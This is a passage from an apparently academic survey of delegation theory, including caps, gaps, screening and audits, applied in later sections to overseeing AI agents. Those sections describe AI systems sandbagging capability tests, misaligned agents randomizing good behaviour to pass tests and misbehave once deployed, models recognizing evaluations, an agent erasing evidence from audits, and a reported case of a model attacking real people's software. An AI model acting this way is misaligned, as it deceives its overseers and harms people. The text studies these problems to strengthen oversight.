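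A principal who deals with a long series of agents may not need a formal commitment, since she would lose the next agent's trust if she overruled the current one. In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2004) model such a principal and find that simple limits of this kind can still be the best arrangement when the bias is small.

### When a single interval is best

Holmström showed in 1977 that, in the running example, the client cannot do better with a more complicated permitted set, such as one with a gap in the middle. Suppose b = 0.1 and she forbids everything between 0.4 and 0.6. An adviser who wanted to invest 0.45 now invests 0.4, which is better for the client, but one who wanted to invest 0.55 now invests 0.6, which is worse for her. The average error stays the same, but the errors vary more. Because her loss is the square of the error, her average loss in the affected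 states rises from 0.01 to 0.0133.

A gap can pay only if the states in its lower half are much more likely than those in its upper half. Alonso and Matouschek found the exact conditions for squared losses in their 2008 paper, and Amador and Bagwell extended them to a wider class of payoffs. When the bias is constant and the losses are squared, a cap is the best permitted set if and only if two conditions hold. Here f is the probability density of the state and f′ its slope:

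- f(θ) + b f′(θ) ≥ 0 for every θ below k;
- E[θ′ | θ′ ≥ θ] ≤ θ + b for every θ above k, with equality at k.

The first condition rules out gaps below the cap. It fails only where the density falls steeply, which for b = 0.1 means by more than 63 percent for each rise of 0.1 in the state. The second condition rules out adding a single action above the cap. The agent would take such an action only in the highest states, and the condition means that even there the principal would on average prefer the cap. A uniformly distributed state satisfies both conditions.

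Amador and Bagwell apply their result to tariffs. Members of the World Trade Organization mostly agree on maximum tariffs and leave each government free to charge less. In the model, a government knows how much pressure it faces from its own industries, but its trading partners do not. Under fairly general conditions, the best agreement is a cap, and governments under little pressure set their tariffs below it. Real tariffs are often well below their caps. Amador and Bagwell cite an estimate that world trade would fall by 9.9 percent if the major economies raised their tariffs to their caps.

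They also ask whether the principal should allow exceptions to anyone willing to go through a wasteful procedure, such as pointless paperwork, that burdens both sides equally. In the running example she should not, because although the paperwork would discourage some unnecessary requests, the burden would outweigh the benefit.

Leaving a gap in the middle of the permitted choices works better than a cap or a floor when the agent's choices respond too weakly to the state. Suppose a developer wants a coding agent to spend between 0 and 30 hours testing a change, depending on how risky it is, with every level of risk equally likely. The agent's preferred time also rises with risk, but only from 10 to 20 hours, so it tests trivial changes too much and dangerous ones too little. A cap or a floor would only push its choices further towards the middle. If the developer permits only 7.5 or 22.5 hours,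 the agent picks 7.5 for the safer half of the changes and 22.5 for the riskier half. The mean squared error from the developer's ideal is then 18.75, compared with 33.3 under full discretion and 75 if she fixes 15 hours for everything.

Melumad and Shibano (1991) analysed cases of this kind in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*. *Generalized Delegation* (Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo, 2025) shows that the best permitted set can consist of two extreme options when the principal's ideal moves more than twice as fast as the agent's. In the testing example, the principal's ideal moves three times as fast. An agent with a constant bias doesn't have this problem, because its ideal moves exactly as fast as the principal's.

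### The ally principle and the uncertainty principle

Suppose the right share is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width w. The best cap is then b below the top of the range, and the adviser's lowest choice is b above the bottom. His choices therefore span a range of

w − 2b.

Two principles here go back to Holmström. Under the *ally principle*, an agent whose preferences are closer to the principal's should get more discretion. Under the *uncertainty principle*, an agent should get more discretion when the principal is less certain about the state. For example, an adviser with a bias of 0.1 can choose from a range 0.8 wide when the client knows nothing, but gets no discretion if she already knows that the right share is between 0.4 and 0.6. Another form of the ally principle is that a principal choosing between two equally informed agents should appoint the less biased one.

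Political scientists use both principles to explain how much power legislatures give to government agencies. *Spatial Models of Delegation* (Bendor and Meirowitz, 2004) tests how far these results depend on the standard assumptions. It finds that surprisingly few depend on the principal's dislike of risk, although many accounts treat delegation as a kind of insurance. A surprising number do depend on the assumption, which had received little attention, that uncertainty is the same whatever policy the agency chooses. The running example also assumes this, since an adviser who knows the state can hit any target exactly. But a real agency may have to choose between a familiar policy with predictable effects and a new one whose effects even its experts can't foresee.

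Laussel and Long (2019) find that the uncertainty principle still holds when voters don't know a politician's preferences. In their model, the best constitution sets both a floor and a cap on policy, and the range between them widens as the state becomes more uncertain. In *Delegating to Enemies*, Gersen and Vermeule (2012) argue that the ally principle has failed in many cases in history and institutional practice. These cases don't refute the model, because the principle applies only when all else is equal, and an opponent may be better informed than any available ally. But the theory also has exceptions, in which the principle fails even when all else is equal.

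### When the right action takes only a few values

Some problems have only a few possible answers. Suppose a software flaw calls for either a one-line fix (0) or a complete rewrite (1), with equal probability, and the agent has a bias of 0.4. Under full discretion, the agent would always do 0.4 too much. If the developer permits only 0 and 1, the agent picks the right one every time, because even when a one-line fix is right, the 0.4 it would prefer is closer to 0 than to 1. The developer loses nothing, and the same holds for any bias up to 1/2.

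The permitted set works because it rules out compromises. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, compare the set to a judge's instructions to a jury. Jurors who are unsure whether a defendant committed murder may be tempted to convict on a lesser charge, even if they know the lesser offence did not take place. To prevent this, the judge tells them to convict only on a charge they agree is proven.

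With few states, the ally principle holds only loosely. Suppose the right action is 0, 0.5 or 1, with equal probability. If the principal permits only those three actions, any agent with a bias of up to 0.25 will choose the right one, so the principal has no reason to prefer an unbiased agent to one with a bias of 0.2. At a bias of 0.3, the agent would choose 0.5 when 0 was right, so the best permitted set becomes about 0.03, 0.57 and 1.03. At a bias of 0.35, it is about 0.07, 0.63 and 1.07. The more biased agent has just as many options, but all of them are higher. In a revised version of the paper, Anesi and Seidmann (2011) show that a small increase in bias usually shifts the options upwards without removing any. The top option can be higher than anything the principal would ever want, because the agent would choose a more moderate top option in lower states too.

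The uncertainty principle can fail as well. Suppose the right action is 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability, and the bias is 0.3. By permitting only those two actions, the principal gets the right one every time. (In the lower state the agent is indifferent, and these models assume that it then does what the principal prefers.) She would lose 0.09 by deciding alone, so delegation is worth 0.09 to her. Now suppose that the lower value is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, which makes the state more uncertain. An agent who sees 0.3 wants 0.6 and would pick 0.8 over 0.2. To prevent this, the principal has to permit 0.3 and 0.9 instead, and she loses 0.015. She would now lose 0.095 by deciding alone, so delegation is worth only 0.08.

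Anesi and Seidmann also find that the principal can prefer an agent who knows less. This happens even in the running example if the bias is 0.2 and the adviser can tell only whether the right share is above or below 0.5. The client permits him to invest 0.25 or 0.75. When the right share is in the lower half, he wants to invest 0.45 on average, which is closer to 0.25 than to 0.75, so he chooses 0.25, as she would want. Her loss is 0.0208, compared with 0.0293 with a fully informed adviser under the best cap. The less-informed adviser can't use small differences in the right share to shade his choice upwards, and the client gains more from this than she loses in precision.

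### Agents who may not know the state

An agent may know no more than the principal. An adviser with a bias of 0.1 who has learned nothing will invest 0.6, the average right share plus his bias, while the client would prefer 0.5. A cap of 0.9 does not prevent this. *Delegation to a potentially uninformed agent* (Semenov, 2012) shows that the principal should often forbid a range of actions around the one an uninformed agent prefers.

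Suppose the adviser is uninformed half the time. The client then does best to permit investments up to about 0.51 and from about 0.69 to the cap, which is still 0.9. An uninformed adviser can no longer invest 0.6 and chooses 0.51 instead, which is almost what the client wants. The gap also distorts some of an informed adviser's choices, but this raises the client's loss when the adviser is informed only from 0.0087 to 0.0092. Her overall loss falls from 0.0510 to 0.0463.

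With a larger bias, the upper part of the permitted set shrinks to a single point, and with a very large bias it disappears. Semenov finds that when there is a single point, it lies above the cap for an agent who is certain to be informed. Both principles can then fail, because the permitted actions span a wider range for an agent who might know nothing.

### Agents who must gather information

So far the agent has been informed without having to work for it. Ball and Gao study an agent who starts out uninformed and must make an effort to learn the state. The harder it tries, the more likely it is to succeed, and the principal sees neither its effort nor whether it succeeded. A coding agent might be in this position if its training penalized long investigations.

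The permitted set now affects how much the agent learns. An agent with little discretion has little use for information, so the principal may want to raise the cap. She can also make staying uninformed less attractive by forbidding the action an uninformed agent would choose. For example, a coding agent that has not read the code would probably make a medium-sized change to be safe. If the developer permits only small and large changes, the agent has more reason to find out which is right for the flaw. Ball and Gao prove that when the bias is small, the best permitted set always has both a cap and such a gap. They also find cases in which the principal should permit an action that both sides agree is too high in every state. The agent takes this action only after learning that the state is very high, and having the option gives it another reason to investigate.

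In this setting, a slightly biased adviser can be better for the client than an unbiased one. Suppose she wants to punish ignorance by forbidding investments around 0.5. An unbiased adviser who has learned nothing would want to invest exactly 0.5, and so would she, so the ban hurts her as much as him. But an uninformed adviser with a small bias wants to invest slightly more than 0.5. She can forbid that amount and still permit 0.5, so the ban motivates him to learn but hurts her less.

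The benefit of choosing a slightly biased agent over an unbiased one is small. In the version of the running example that Ball and Gao solve numerically, the best bias is never more than about 0.045, while delegation to an informed agent is worthwhile up to a bias of 0.5. When the cost of effort makes this benefit nearly as large as it can be, the best bias is 0.036. Choosing an agent with that bias reduces the principal's loss by about 0.0007, which equals her loss from a bias of 0.027 in an agent who already knew the state. The benefit also depends on a real chance that the agent learns little despite trying. It gives a principal a reason not to put much effort into removing a small remaining bias from an agent that has to do its own research, but no reason to accept a large bias.

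### Caps on AI agents

Developers and users already set limits of this kind. A company may let an AI agent spend up to $500 without approval, or let a coding agent change up to 200 lines in one patch. Tool permissions work similarly if the principal can rank them by how much they let the agent do, for example from reading files to editing a copy, changing the live system and deleting data. Bergemann and colleagues treat such permissions as the extreme case of a reward scheme, in which each action is either allowed or forbidden. Their example is a user deciding how much computer access to give an AI system.

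To enforce a cap, the principal needs only to detect an action above it in time to block it. A payment system that refuses any charge over $500 does this automatically. She doesn't need to know the state, the agent's reasons, or exactly what it did below the cap. If she detects a violation only afterwards, the cap works only if she can undo the action or make the agent worse off for having taken it.

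She also has to apply the limit to the total over the task, because an agent that may spend $500 at a time can make three purchases of $400. Gaps in the permitted set are harder to enforce, because an agent that may not make a medium-sized change can make several small ones that add up to it. Sets with gaps are therefore most useful where the agent acts once, or where the system can reliably add up its actions.

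The system may also measure something other than what the principal cares about. A limit of 200 lines doesn't stop a one-line change that deletes a database. An agent biased towards drastic changes could stay within the limit and still do far more than the flaw required. Real actions vary in many such dimensions. Kleiner extends the conditions for interval delegation to these decisions, where the permitted set becomes a region with a smooth boundary, but the principal can enforce that boundary only in the dimensions she can measure.

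A record of the agent's actions also helps her check whether she has set the cap correctly. With a cap of 0.9, an agent with a bias of 0.1 should reach the cap in 20 percent of cases, and one with a bias of 0.3 in 40 percent. Moderate mistakes in setting the cap do not add much to her loss. If the bias is really 0.3, her loss is 0.063 with a cap of 0.9, compared with 0.054 under the best cap and 0.09 with no cap. Choosing a cap when the bias is unknown from the start is a harder problem.

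## When the agent's bias or ability is unknown

The best cap for a known bias b is 1 − b, but a principal who doesn't know the bias can't learn it just by asking the agent. Suppose the client promises to set the cap at 1 minus whatever bias her adviser reports. If an adviser with a bias of 0.3 admits it, he gets a cap of 0.7 and his expected loss is 0.072. If he reports no bias, he gets a cap of 1 and his expected loss is only 0.009. Every adviser wants the loosest cap available, so all of them report a bias of zero.

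### Offering a choice of limits

The client could instead offer several permitted sets and see which one the adviser picks. Economists call this *screening*, and they call offering everyone the same terms *pooling*. For example, American regulators in the 1990s let the regional Bell telephone companies choose between price caps and plans for sharing their earnings.

Letting an adviser choose between two caps tells the client nothing about his bias, because every adviser picks the higher one. To deter a badly biased adviser from choosing the higher cap, the client has to attach something to it that he dislikes more than a mildly biased adviser does. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) shows that she can do this by forbidding some actions in the middle of the range. Whether this is worth doing depends on how heavily she weighs large errors.

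Suppose for a moment that losses are absolute rather than squared, so that a miss of 0.2 counts only twice as much as a miss of 0.1. The adviser's bias is 0.1 or 0.3, with equal probability. The best common cap is then 0.8. The client could instead offer two options before the adviser studies the markets:

- any share up to 0.81, except those between 0.45 and 0.65;
- any share from 0.3 to 0.79.

The adviser with the smaller bias takes the option with the gap because he sometimes wants to invest less than 0.3, which the other option forbids. The adviser with the larger bias never wants to invest less than 0.3, so that limit doesn't affect him. For him, the first option's higher cap exactly makes up for its gap, so he is willing to take the second option. The less biased adviser therefore accepts the more extreme set, which is the opposite of what one might expect.

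This lowers the client's expected loss only slightly, from 0.155 to 0.154. With absolute losses, unlike squared ones, the gap itself does not increase her expected loss, because it makes some of the adviser's errors larger and others smaller by the same amount.

Tanner proves that when the principal dislikes large errors enough, one cap for all agents is the best she can do, whatever the possible biases and however likely each is. When she dislikes them less, she should screen. The result assumes that she cannot pay the agent, that the agent knows its bias before it learns the state, and that the bias carries no information about the state.

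### The best common cap

Bergemann and colleagues find the best common cap for squared losses. The reasoning takes only a few steps. Raising a cap c slightly changes the action only in the states where the cap binds, which run from c − b to 1. In those below c, the action is already too high, and raising the cap makes it worse. In those above c, the action is too low, and raising the cap improves it. Adding up both effects, the principal's loss changes at the rate

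b² − (1 − c)².

If she knows b, she stops where this is zero, at c = 1 − b. If she doesn't, she averages b² over the biases she considers possible, which gives

c = 1 − √E[b²].

Suppose the adviser's bias is 0 or 0.3, with equal probability. The average of b² is 0.045, so the cap is about 0.788. The client loses 0.0032 if the adviser is unbiased, because the cap sometimes stops him from choosing the action she prefers, and 0.0561 if his bias is 0.3. Her expected loss is 0.0296, compared with 0.045 under full discretion. If she knew the bias, she would give the unbiased adviser no cap and the biased one a cap of 0.7, and her expected loss would be 0.027. A single cap therefore achieves most of the reduction in loss, relative to full discretion, that she could get by knowing the bias.

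The common cap is tighter than 0.85, the best cap for an agent known to have the average bias of 0.15. Squaring the biases gives large ones extra weight, so uncertainty about the bias calls for a tighter cap. Uncertainty also makes a cap more valuable. For an agent with a bias of either 0 or 0.4, the best cap is about 0.717, which reduces the principal's loss from 0.08 to 0.044.

Bergemann and colleagues prove that no incentive-compatible menu of permitted sets does better than this cap. They start from an arbitrary menu and replace each set with a cap that the type choosing it likes equally well. This never raises the principal's loss. More biased types then have caps at least as high as less biased types do, because otherwise they would have picked a different option. But the principal wants more biased types to have lower caps, so she does at least as well by moving all the caps to a single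 value in between.

The formula holds only if the cap is at least as high as every possible bias. Suppose a developer is 99 percent sure that a coding agent has a bias of 0.1 but sees a 1 percent chance that its bias is 5. The formula would give a cap of 0.49, which is far too tight. It squares the 5, which greatly exaggerates the danger, because an agent with a bias of 5 hits any sensible cap in every state and so does no more harm than one with a bias of 1. The best single cap is about 0.868, not much tighter than the 0.9 she would set if she were certain the bias was 0.1. It reduces her expected loss from 0.26 under full discretion to about 0.011. A cap is therefore good protection against a small chance of an extreme bias, provided the agent cannot get round it.

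### Lower bias and better knowledge of it

A developer can improve matters either by making the agent less biased on average or by making its bias more predictable. Bergemann and colleagues call the second *interpretability* and measure it by the variance of the bias, where a lower variance means greater interpretability. Since the average of b² equals the squared average bias plus the variance, the formula for the cap becomes

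c = 1 − √(b̄² + σ²),

where b̄ is the average bias and σ² its variance.

Lowering the square of the average bias by 0.01 loosens the cap exactly as much as lowering the variance by 0.01, so the two improvements are substitutes in setting the cap. For example, an agent with a known bias of 0.212 gets the same cap of 0.788 as one whose bias could be either 0 or 0.3.

Each improvement helps the principal more as the other increases, so the two are complements in value.

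| Possible bias | Best cap | Loss under full discretion | Loss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for certain | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.0087 |
| 0 or 0.2 | 0.859 | 0.02 | 0.0154 |
| 0.3 for certain | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.0540 |
| 0.2 or 0.4 | 0.684 | 0.10 | 0.0549 |
| 0.35 for certain | 0.65 | 0.1225 | 0.0653 |
| 0.15 or 0.55 | 0.597 | 0.1625 | 0.0622 |

Removing the same amount of uncertainty about the agent's bias lowers the loss by 0.0068 when the average bias is 0.1, but by only 0.0009 when the average is 0.3. Under full discretion, the reduction would be 0.01 in both cases. The reductions differ because the agent with the lower average bias has more discretion, so the loss depends more on its actual bias. A tight cap removes most of the difference between a somewhat biased agent and a very biased one.

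The last two rows of the table show that a more predictable bias can even leave the principal worse off. She loses more with an agent whose bias is certainly 0.35 than with one whose bias is either 0.15 or 0.55. With a given cap c, an agent with bias b causes her a loss of

cb² − (2/3)b³ + (1 − c)³/3.

For small biases, the squared term dominates and uncertainty about the bias hurts the principal. The cubed term reflects the cap's growing effect on more biased agents. Once the average bias exceeds half the cap, a little more uncertainty helps the principal, because she gains more when the bias is below average than she loses when it is above. When she is almost certain of the bias, this happens at an average bias of 1/3.

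A developer who can commit to her rules cannot lose by studying an agent she already has. If its bias is either 0.15 or 0.55 and she finds out which, she can set the right cap in the first case and decide alone in the second. Her average loss is then about 0.051, compared with 0.062 if she doesn't know. "Interpretability" usually means this kind of study, examining a particular model to find out how it works. The surprising result instead concerns the choice between a method of producing agents that gives a reliably moderate bias and one that gives a bias that could be low or high.

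The same model applies to training, since some training methods may lower an agent's average bias but make the remaining bias harder to predict. Bergemann and colleagues give an example in which lowering the average bias increases its spread. A developer who plans to give the agent full discretion chooses an average bias of about 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.11. One who plans to use a cap trains further, to an average of about 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.20, because the cap limits the damage from the most biased agents that might result. Choosing the training method before the limits would therefore lead to the wrong method.

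### An adviser that may be wholly opposed

An agent with a constant bias still wants the action to rise with the state. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider a worse case, in which an AI adviser either shares the principal's goal or wants the exact opposite, and the principal cannot tell which. She controls what information the adviser sees, and she makes the final decision herself.

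Their example is a risky medical treatment that a hospital knows would help 40 percent of patients and harm the other 60 percent. The hospital gains 1 for each patient the treatment helps, loses 1 for each it harms, and gets 0 for each patient left untreated. Without advice, the hospital treats nobody, because treating everybody would give it an average of −0.2 per patient.

The hospital now gives the AI an attribute that divides patients into two groups, one with 40 percent of patients and the other with 60 percent. The hospital doesn't know how the attribute relates to the need for treatment. The AI reports what share of each group needs treatment, and the hospital treats any group whose reported share is at least half. The hospital knows that 40 percent of all patients need treatment, so it can check only whether the reported shares imply that overall figure.

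In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and the AI reports this truthfully. The hospital treats them and earns 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the groups are the same but the AI is hostile. It reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60 percent is 40 percent, so the report passes the check. The hospital then treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient.

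The hospital can reduce this risk by giving the AI a less useful attribute. Suppose the attribute picks out slightly less than 20 percent of patients. To get the rest treated, a hostile AI would have to report that at least half of them need it. That would be more than 40 percent of all patients, so the hospital would know the report was false. The AI can cause wrong treatment only in the small group, so the worst case improves to about −0.2. But the best case falls to 0.2, because even an honest AI can now identify only half of the patients who need treatment.

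How much the hospital should reveal depends on the weight it gives the best case. If the weight is below one half, it should reveal nothing and treat nobody. Between one half and two thirds, it should use the attribute that picks out slightly less than 20 percent, and above two thirds it should use the 40/60 split. Fudenberg and Liang call these three choices distrust, hedge and trust. The weight is not quite the probability that the AI is honest, because the hospital doesn't benefit from an honest AI unless the attribute also predicts who needs treatment, and the best case requires both.

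When the known data clearly favor one decision, the hospital does not need the intermediate choice as a separate compromise. Suppose only 25 percent of patients need the treatment. An attribute that separates 1 percent of patients from the rest lets the AI cause at most 1 percent to be treated wrongly, since the hospital would never believe that half of the other 99 percent needed the treatment. As the hospital lets the AI influence a larger share of patients, up to 25 percent, the best case improves and the worst case worsens at the same rate.

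Fudenberg and Liang also let the hospital limit how strongly an attribute can predict the need for treatment. When at most a third of patients need treatment and the hospital gives some weight to both cases, the best attributes identify patients who definitely need it and leave the others mixed together. The AI can then give decisive evidence for treating a patient but not against it.

Limiting what an adviser can see, like limiting what an agent can do, reduces the number of decisions a hostile system can ruin. But this method relies on trustworthy data. If the true share of patients who need treatment is 30 percent and the hospital believes it is 40, a hostile AI can exploit the difference and an honest one may fail the check. The method also relies on the AI having no other source of information about the patients, which is easier to ensure for a system that only analyses a table than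 for one that can search hospital records.

### Tests of ability

A principal may also be unsure what an agent can do. Developers test AI models' abilities before release, but a capable model can fail a test on purpose, which AI researchers call *sandbagging*. A low score therefore does not show that a model is weak. A high score still proves ability, because a model cannot pass a test that is beyond it.

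Bergemann and colleagues add this one-way imitation to the running example. An agent of ability c can take only actions up to c. The principal knows how the agent's bias depends on its ability, so if she knew its ability, she would also know its bias. She sets a cap for each test score.

The principal's caps must never fall as the score rises, because otherwise more capable agents would aim for a lower score to get a higher cap. Whether this constraint matters depends on whether bias rises or falls with ability.

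Suppose first that bias falls with ability. The agent is equally likely to be strong, with an ability of 1 and no bias, or weak, with an ability of 0.8 and a bias of 0.3. The principal wants to give the strong agent a cap of 1 and the weak one a cap of 0.7, so she offers the higher cap only to an agent that passes a hard test. The strong agent passes, since failing would only get it the lower cap. The weak agent would like the higher cap but can't pass. The principal therefore does as well as if she knew the agent's bias. Her expected loss is 0.027, compared with 0.0296 under the best common cap.

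Now suppose the strong agent has a bias of 0.3 and the weak one has none. The principal wants to cap the strong agent at 0.7 and let the weak one go up to 0.8, the highest it can go. If she ties these caps to the test result, the strong agent fails on purpose to get the looser cap. Her best option is to ignore the test and cap both agents at 0.788. She loses 0.0296 with or without the test, but would lose only 0.0283 if she could observe ability directly.

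Bergemann and colleagues prove that the same holds with any number of ability levels. If bias falls with ability, tests let the principal do as well as if she knew each agent's ability. If bias rises with ability, she does no better with tests than with a common cap. If bias first rises with ability and then falls, she should give the same cap to a range of agents in the middle and a looser one only to agents that prove they are very able. They consider only caps, which are not always optimal in this setting but come close in their simulations.

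No one knows which case describes AI systems. More capable models may better understand what people want, but they may also be better at pursuing goals of their own. The answer matters for the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which set stricter requirements for models that score higher on tests of dangerous abilities. A model that preferred fewer restrictions would have a reason to score low. Bergemann and colleagues cite two 2024 reports in which models deliberately underperformed after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions or to the removal of a skill.

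This problem can arise even if the model does not understand its situation. If developers retrain a model whenever they detect misconduct, the misconduct that remains will tend to be the kind they fail to detect. Repeated retraining can therefore produce a model that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere, even if it never planned to deceive anyone.

Tests of ability are still useful. A developer who wants to know whether a model is capable enough for a difficult job can trust a pass, but a failed test can't prove that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

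### Agents that cannot tell tests from real tasks

A model can adjust its behaviour to a test only if it can tell it is being tested. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that test designers need to allow for such adjustment if the results are to remain informative about deployment. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) work out in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* what a principal could achieve if an agent never knew whether its task was real.

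In one model, an agent is either aligned or misaligned. The principal can test the agent and then decide whether to deploy it, but she cannot restrict or punish it. Tests are worthless if the agent recognizes them, because a misaligned agent then behaves well in every test and badly once deployed.

Now suppose that the agent has no memory of earlier tasks and that tests look exactly like real work. A developer can remove an AI system's memory by resetting it after each task or by running several copies of it. A misaligned agent then has to use the same strategy in every task. It fails the tests and is never deployed if it always behaves badly, but it gains nothing from deployment if it always behaves well. Its best strategy is to choose at random each time, hoping to behave well in every test and badly in the real task.

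Take an example in which the developer gains 1 if a deployed agent behaves well and loses 1 if it behaves badly. The misaligned agent has the opposite payoffs, and both get 0 if she doesn't deploy it. She deploys it only if it behaves well in all N tests. If the agent behaves well with probability p, it passes and then behaves badly with probability pᴺ(1 − p), but it passes and then behaves well with probability pᴺ × p. Its expected payoff is therefore

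pᴺ(1 − 2p),

which is largest when p = N/(2(N + 1)).

With one test, the misaligned agent behaves well, and so passes, a quarter of the time. With three tests, it behaves well 37.5 percent of the time but passes all three only about 5 percent of the time. With ten, it passes them all less than once in 2,500 attempts. It behaves well more often when there are more tests, but never more than half the time, because it would then lose by being deployed. If half of all agents are misaligned, the developer's average payoff from deploying every agent untested is 0. One test raises it to 0.44, three raise it to 0.49, and knowing exactly which agents were misaligned would raise it to 0.5.

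Testing can also improve the behaviour of misaligned agents after deployment. Suppose the misaligned agent gains 4 instead of 1 by behaving badly in the real task. It is willing to behave well up to 80 percent of the time for a chance at that gain. The developer can run a very large number of tests and promise to deploy any agent that behaves well in at least a certain share of them, set slightly below 80 percent. The misaligned agent then behaves well just often enough to pass, and because it can't tell the real task from the tests, it is equally likely to behave well in the real task. The developer's average payoff approaches 0.8, which is more than she would get by deploying only aligned agents.

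This larger gain requires commitment. If the developer expected even misaligned agents to be worth deploying, she would have no reason to act on the test results, and misaligned agents would then have no reason to behave well. Without commitment, she can still earn 0.5 in this example, and two tests are enough.

A developer who cannot erase the agent's memory could instead choose the number of tests at random and keep it secret. Chen and colleagues show that this works as well as memory loss if she can commit to the plan. Without commitment, it fails completely. The number of tests she might run has a maximum, and an agent that remembers passing that many knows that the next task is real. A misaligned agent can wait until then to misbehave, and because the developer foresees this, she gains nothing from the tests.

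The agent may also notice clues about whether it is in a test or doing real work, such as artificial-looking file names or unusually neat user requests. Chen and colleagues find that, with enough tests, the developer can still identify misaligned agents almost perfectly as long as every clue the agent might see in real work also appears in some of the tests. This holds even if the clues are strong and the agent behaves better when they suggest a test. If a clue occurred only in real work, the agent could wait for it and behave badly only then.

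### Evidence that models recognize tests

Current models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96 percent of episodes in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

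This figure makes it hard to assume that a model mistakes tests for real work. The method of Chen and colleagues could still work, because their agent is supposed to wonder whether each task is a test. The method would fail if a model could recognize real work with certainty. To check this, one would need to know how often the same model suspects a test in ordinary use. If it is also suspicious in 96 percent of real tasks, its suspicion doesn't help it tell tests from real work. If it is suspicious in only 5 percent of them, not being suspicious would be a strong sign that the task is real.

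There is some evidence that models can tell tests from real use. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could classify transcripts as one or the other with accuracy well above chance. Their accuracy was still far from perfect, so in theory the developer could compensate by running more tests. In practice, the tests would also have to include everything that happens in real work, such as long projects and users who return for months.

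A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less if it doesn't change what the model does. Anthropic's auditors looked inside Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs that it treated a situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. They found strong signs in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent Claude models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critical post, reports these figures and notes that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

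A model can also be wrong about being tested. In July 2026, during a security test at the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the test. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026), the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Chen and colleagues assume that a misaligned agent behaves well when it thinks it is being tested, but this model treated the supposed test as a reason to go ahead. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers count bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

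## Inspecting the agent's work and its record

Tests before deployment can show what an agent is like, but not whether its latest decision was right. To find that out, the principal has to inspect the decision, which usually takes money or time. A client can pay an independent analyst to work out what share she should have invested, and a developer can ask an engineer to read the code that a coding agent changed. Once the agent has made many decisions, the principal can also put limits on its record as a whole, without looking closely at any single decision.

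### Auditing a single decision

Suppose the client tells her adviser to invest exactly the right share, θ, and audits some of his decisions. An audit costs her k and reveals θ. If he has invested any other share, she corrects the investment to θ and fines him F. (This assumes that she can still undo the investment when she finds the error.)

An adviser who complies ends up with an investment b below the one he wants, so he loses b². If he invests θ + b instead, he loses nothing unless she audits him. If she does, he ends up with θ anyway and also pays the fine, so he loses b² + F. When she audits with probability p, he complies if p(b² + F) is at least b², which means

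p ≥ b²/(b² + F).

A smaller deviation would be no safer for him, because the fine is the same for all of them.

If b = 0.2 and F = 0.36, the client needs to audit 0.04/0.40, or 10 percent, of decisions to make the adviser always comply. Her only loss then comes from the audits. If k = 0.01, each audit adds as much to her loss as a miss of 0.1, so she loses an average of 0.001 per decision. She would lose 0.04 under full discretion and 0.0293 under the best cap.

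The fine is essential because if she only corrected the investment, the adviser would have nothing to lose by trying, and she would have to audit every decision. With a fine of 3.96, she could audit just 1 percent of them. Gary Becker made this argument about crime in 1968. Offenders weigh the gain against the expected penalty, so a severe penalty can replace frequent inspection. Inspections cost money, but a fine that deters everyone costs nothing because it is never imposed. This argument soon reaches a limit with people, who can't pay more than they own and may refuse a job in which one mistake could ruin them.

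A developer can set penalties of any size when training an AI agent. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, find that rare audits can then deter every type of agent under three conditions: the evidence of a violation survives attempts to conceal it, the agent can't learn in advance whether an audit is coming, and the penalty can exceed the reward for the task. If the agent loses less by erasing the evidence than it gains from the violation, no combination of audit rate and penalty will deter every type.

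Even when an audit always finds the truth, a trained agent may not respond to rare, severe penalties as Becker's offender would. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to score well with an automatic grader and audited some of its answers with a better one. An audited answer received the better grader's score, minus a fine if the first grader had overrated it by too much. The audit rate times the fine was always 1, so by Becker's reasoning every combination of the two should have deterred equally well.

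Rare audits with huge fines worked less well than more frequent audits. Two other language models judged the trained model's answers against those it gave before this training. They preferred the new answers 71.4 percent of the time when the audit rate was 20 percent, 67.2 percent when it was 2 percent, and 66.6 percent when there were no audits. Wang and colleagues think part of the reason is that, when fines are rare and huge, a few fined answers dominate each update to the model. Unlike Becker's offender, who knows the odds and calculates, a model in training learns from the penalties it receives. More audits also make grading more accurate, which could improve the answers without any deterrence. But audits without fines, at a rate of 5 percent, raised the figure to only 68 percent, so the fines seem to matter. The models had between one and two billion parameters, which is tiny by current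 standards.

The same experiment also targeted audits at suspicious answers, meaning that two ordinary graders disagreed by more than a set threshold. Per audit, these worked about as well as random audits. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold, so the model may have begun to learn the rule, but the difference from random audits was small enough to be chance.

### Auditing without commitment

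The adviser always complies under the client's audit rule, so the client's audits never find anything. Each audit still costs her 0.01, which she would rather save. Economists call paying to check the facts *costly verification*, and *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) points out that a principal in such models has to commit to paying for checks even though she never catches anyone lying.

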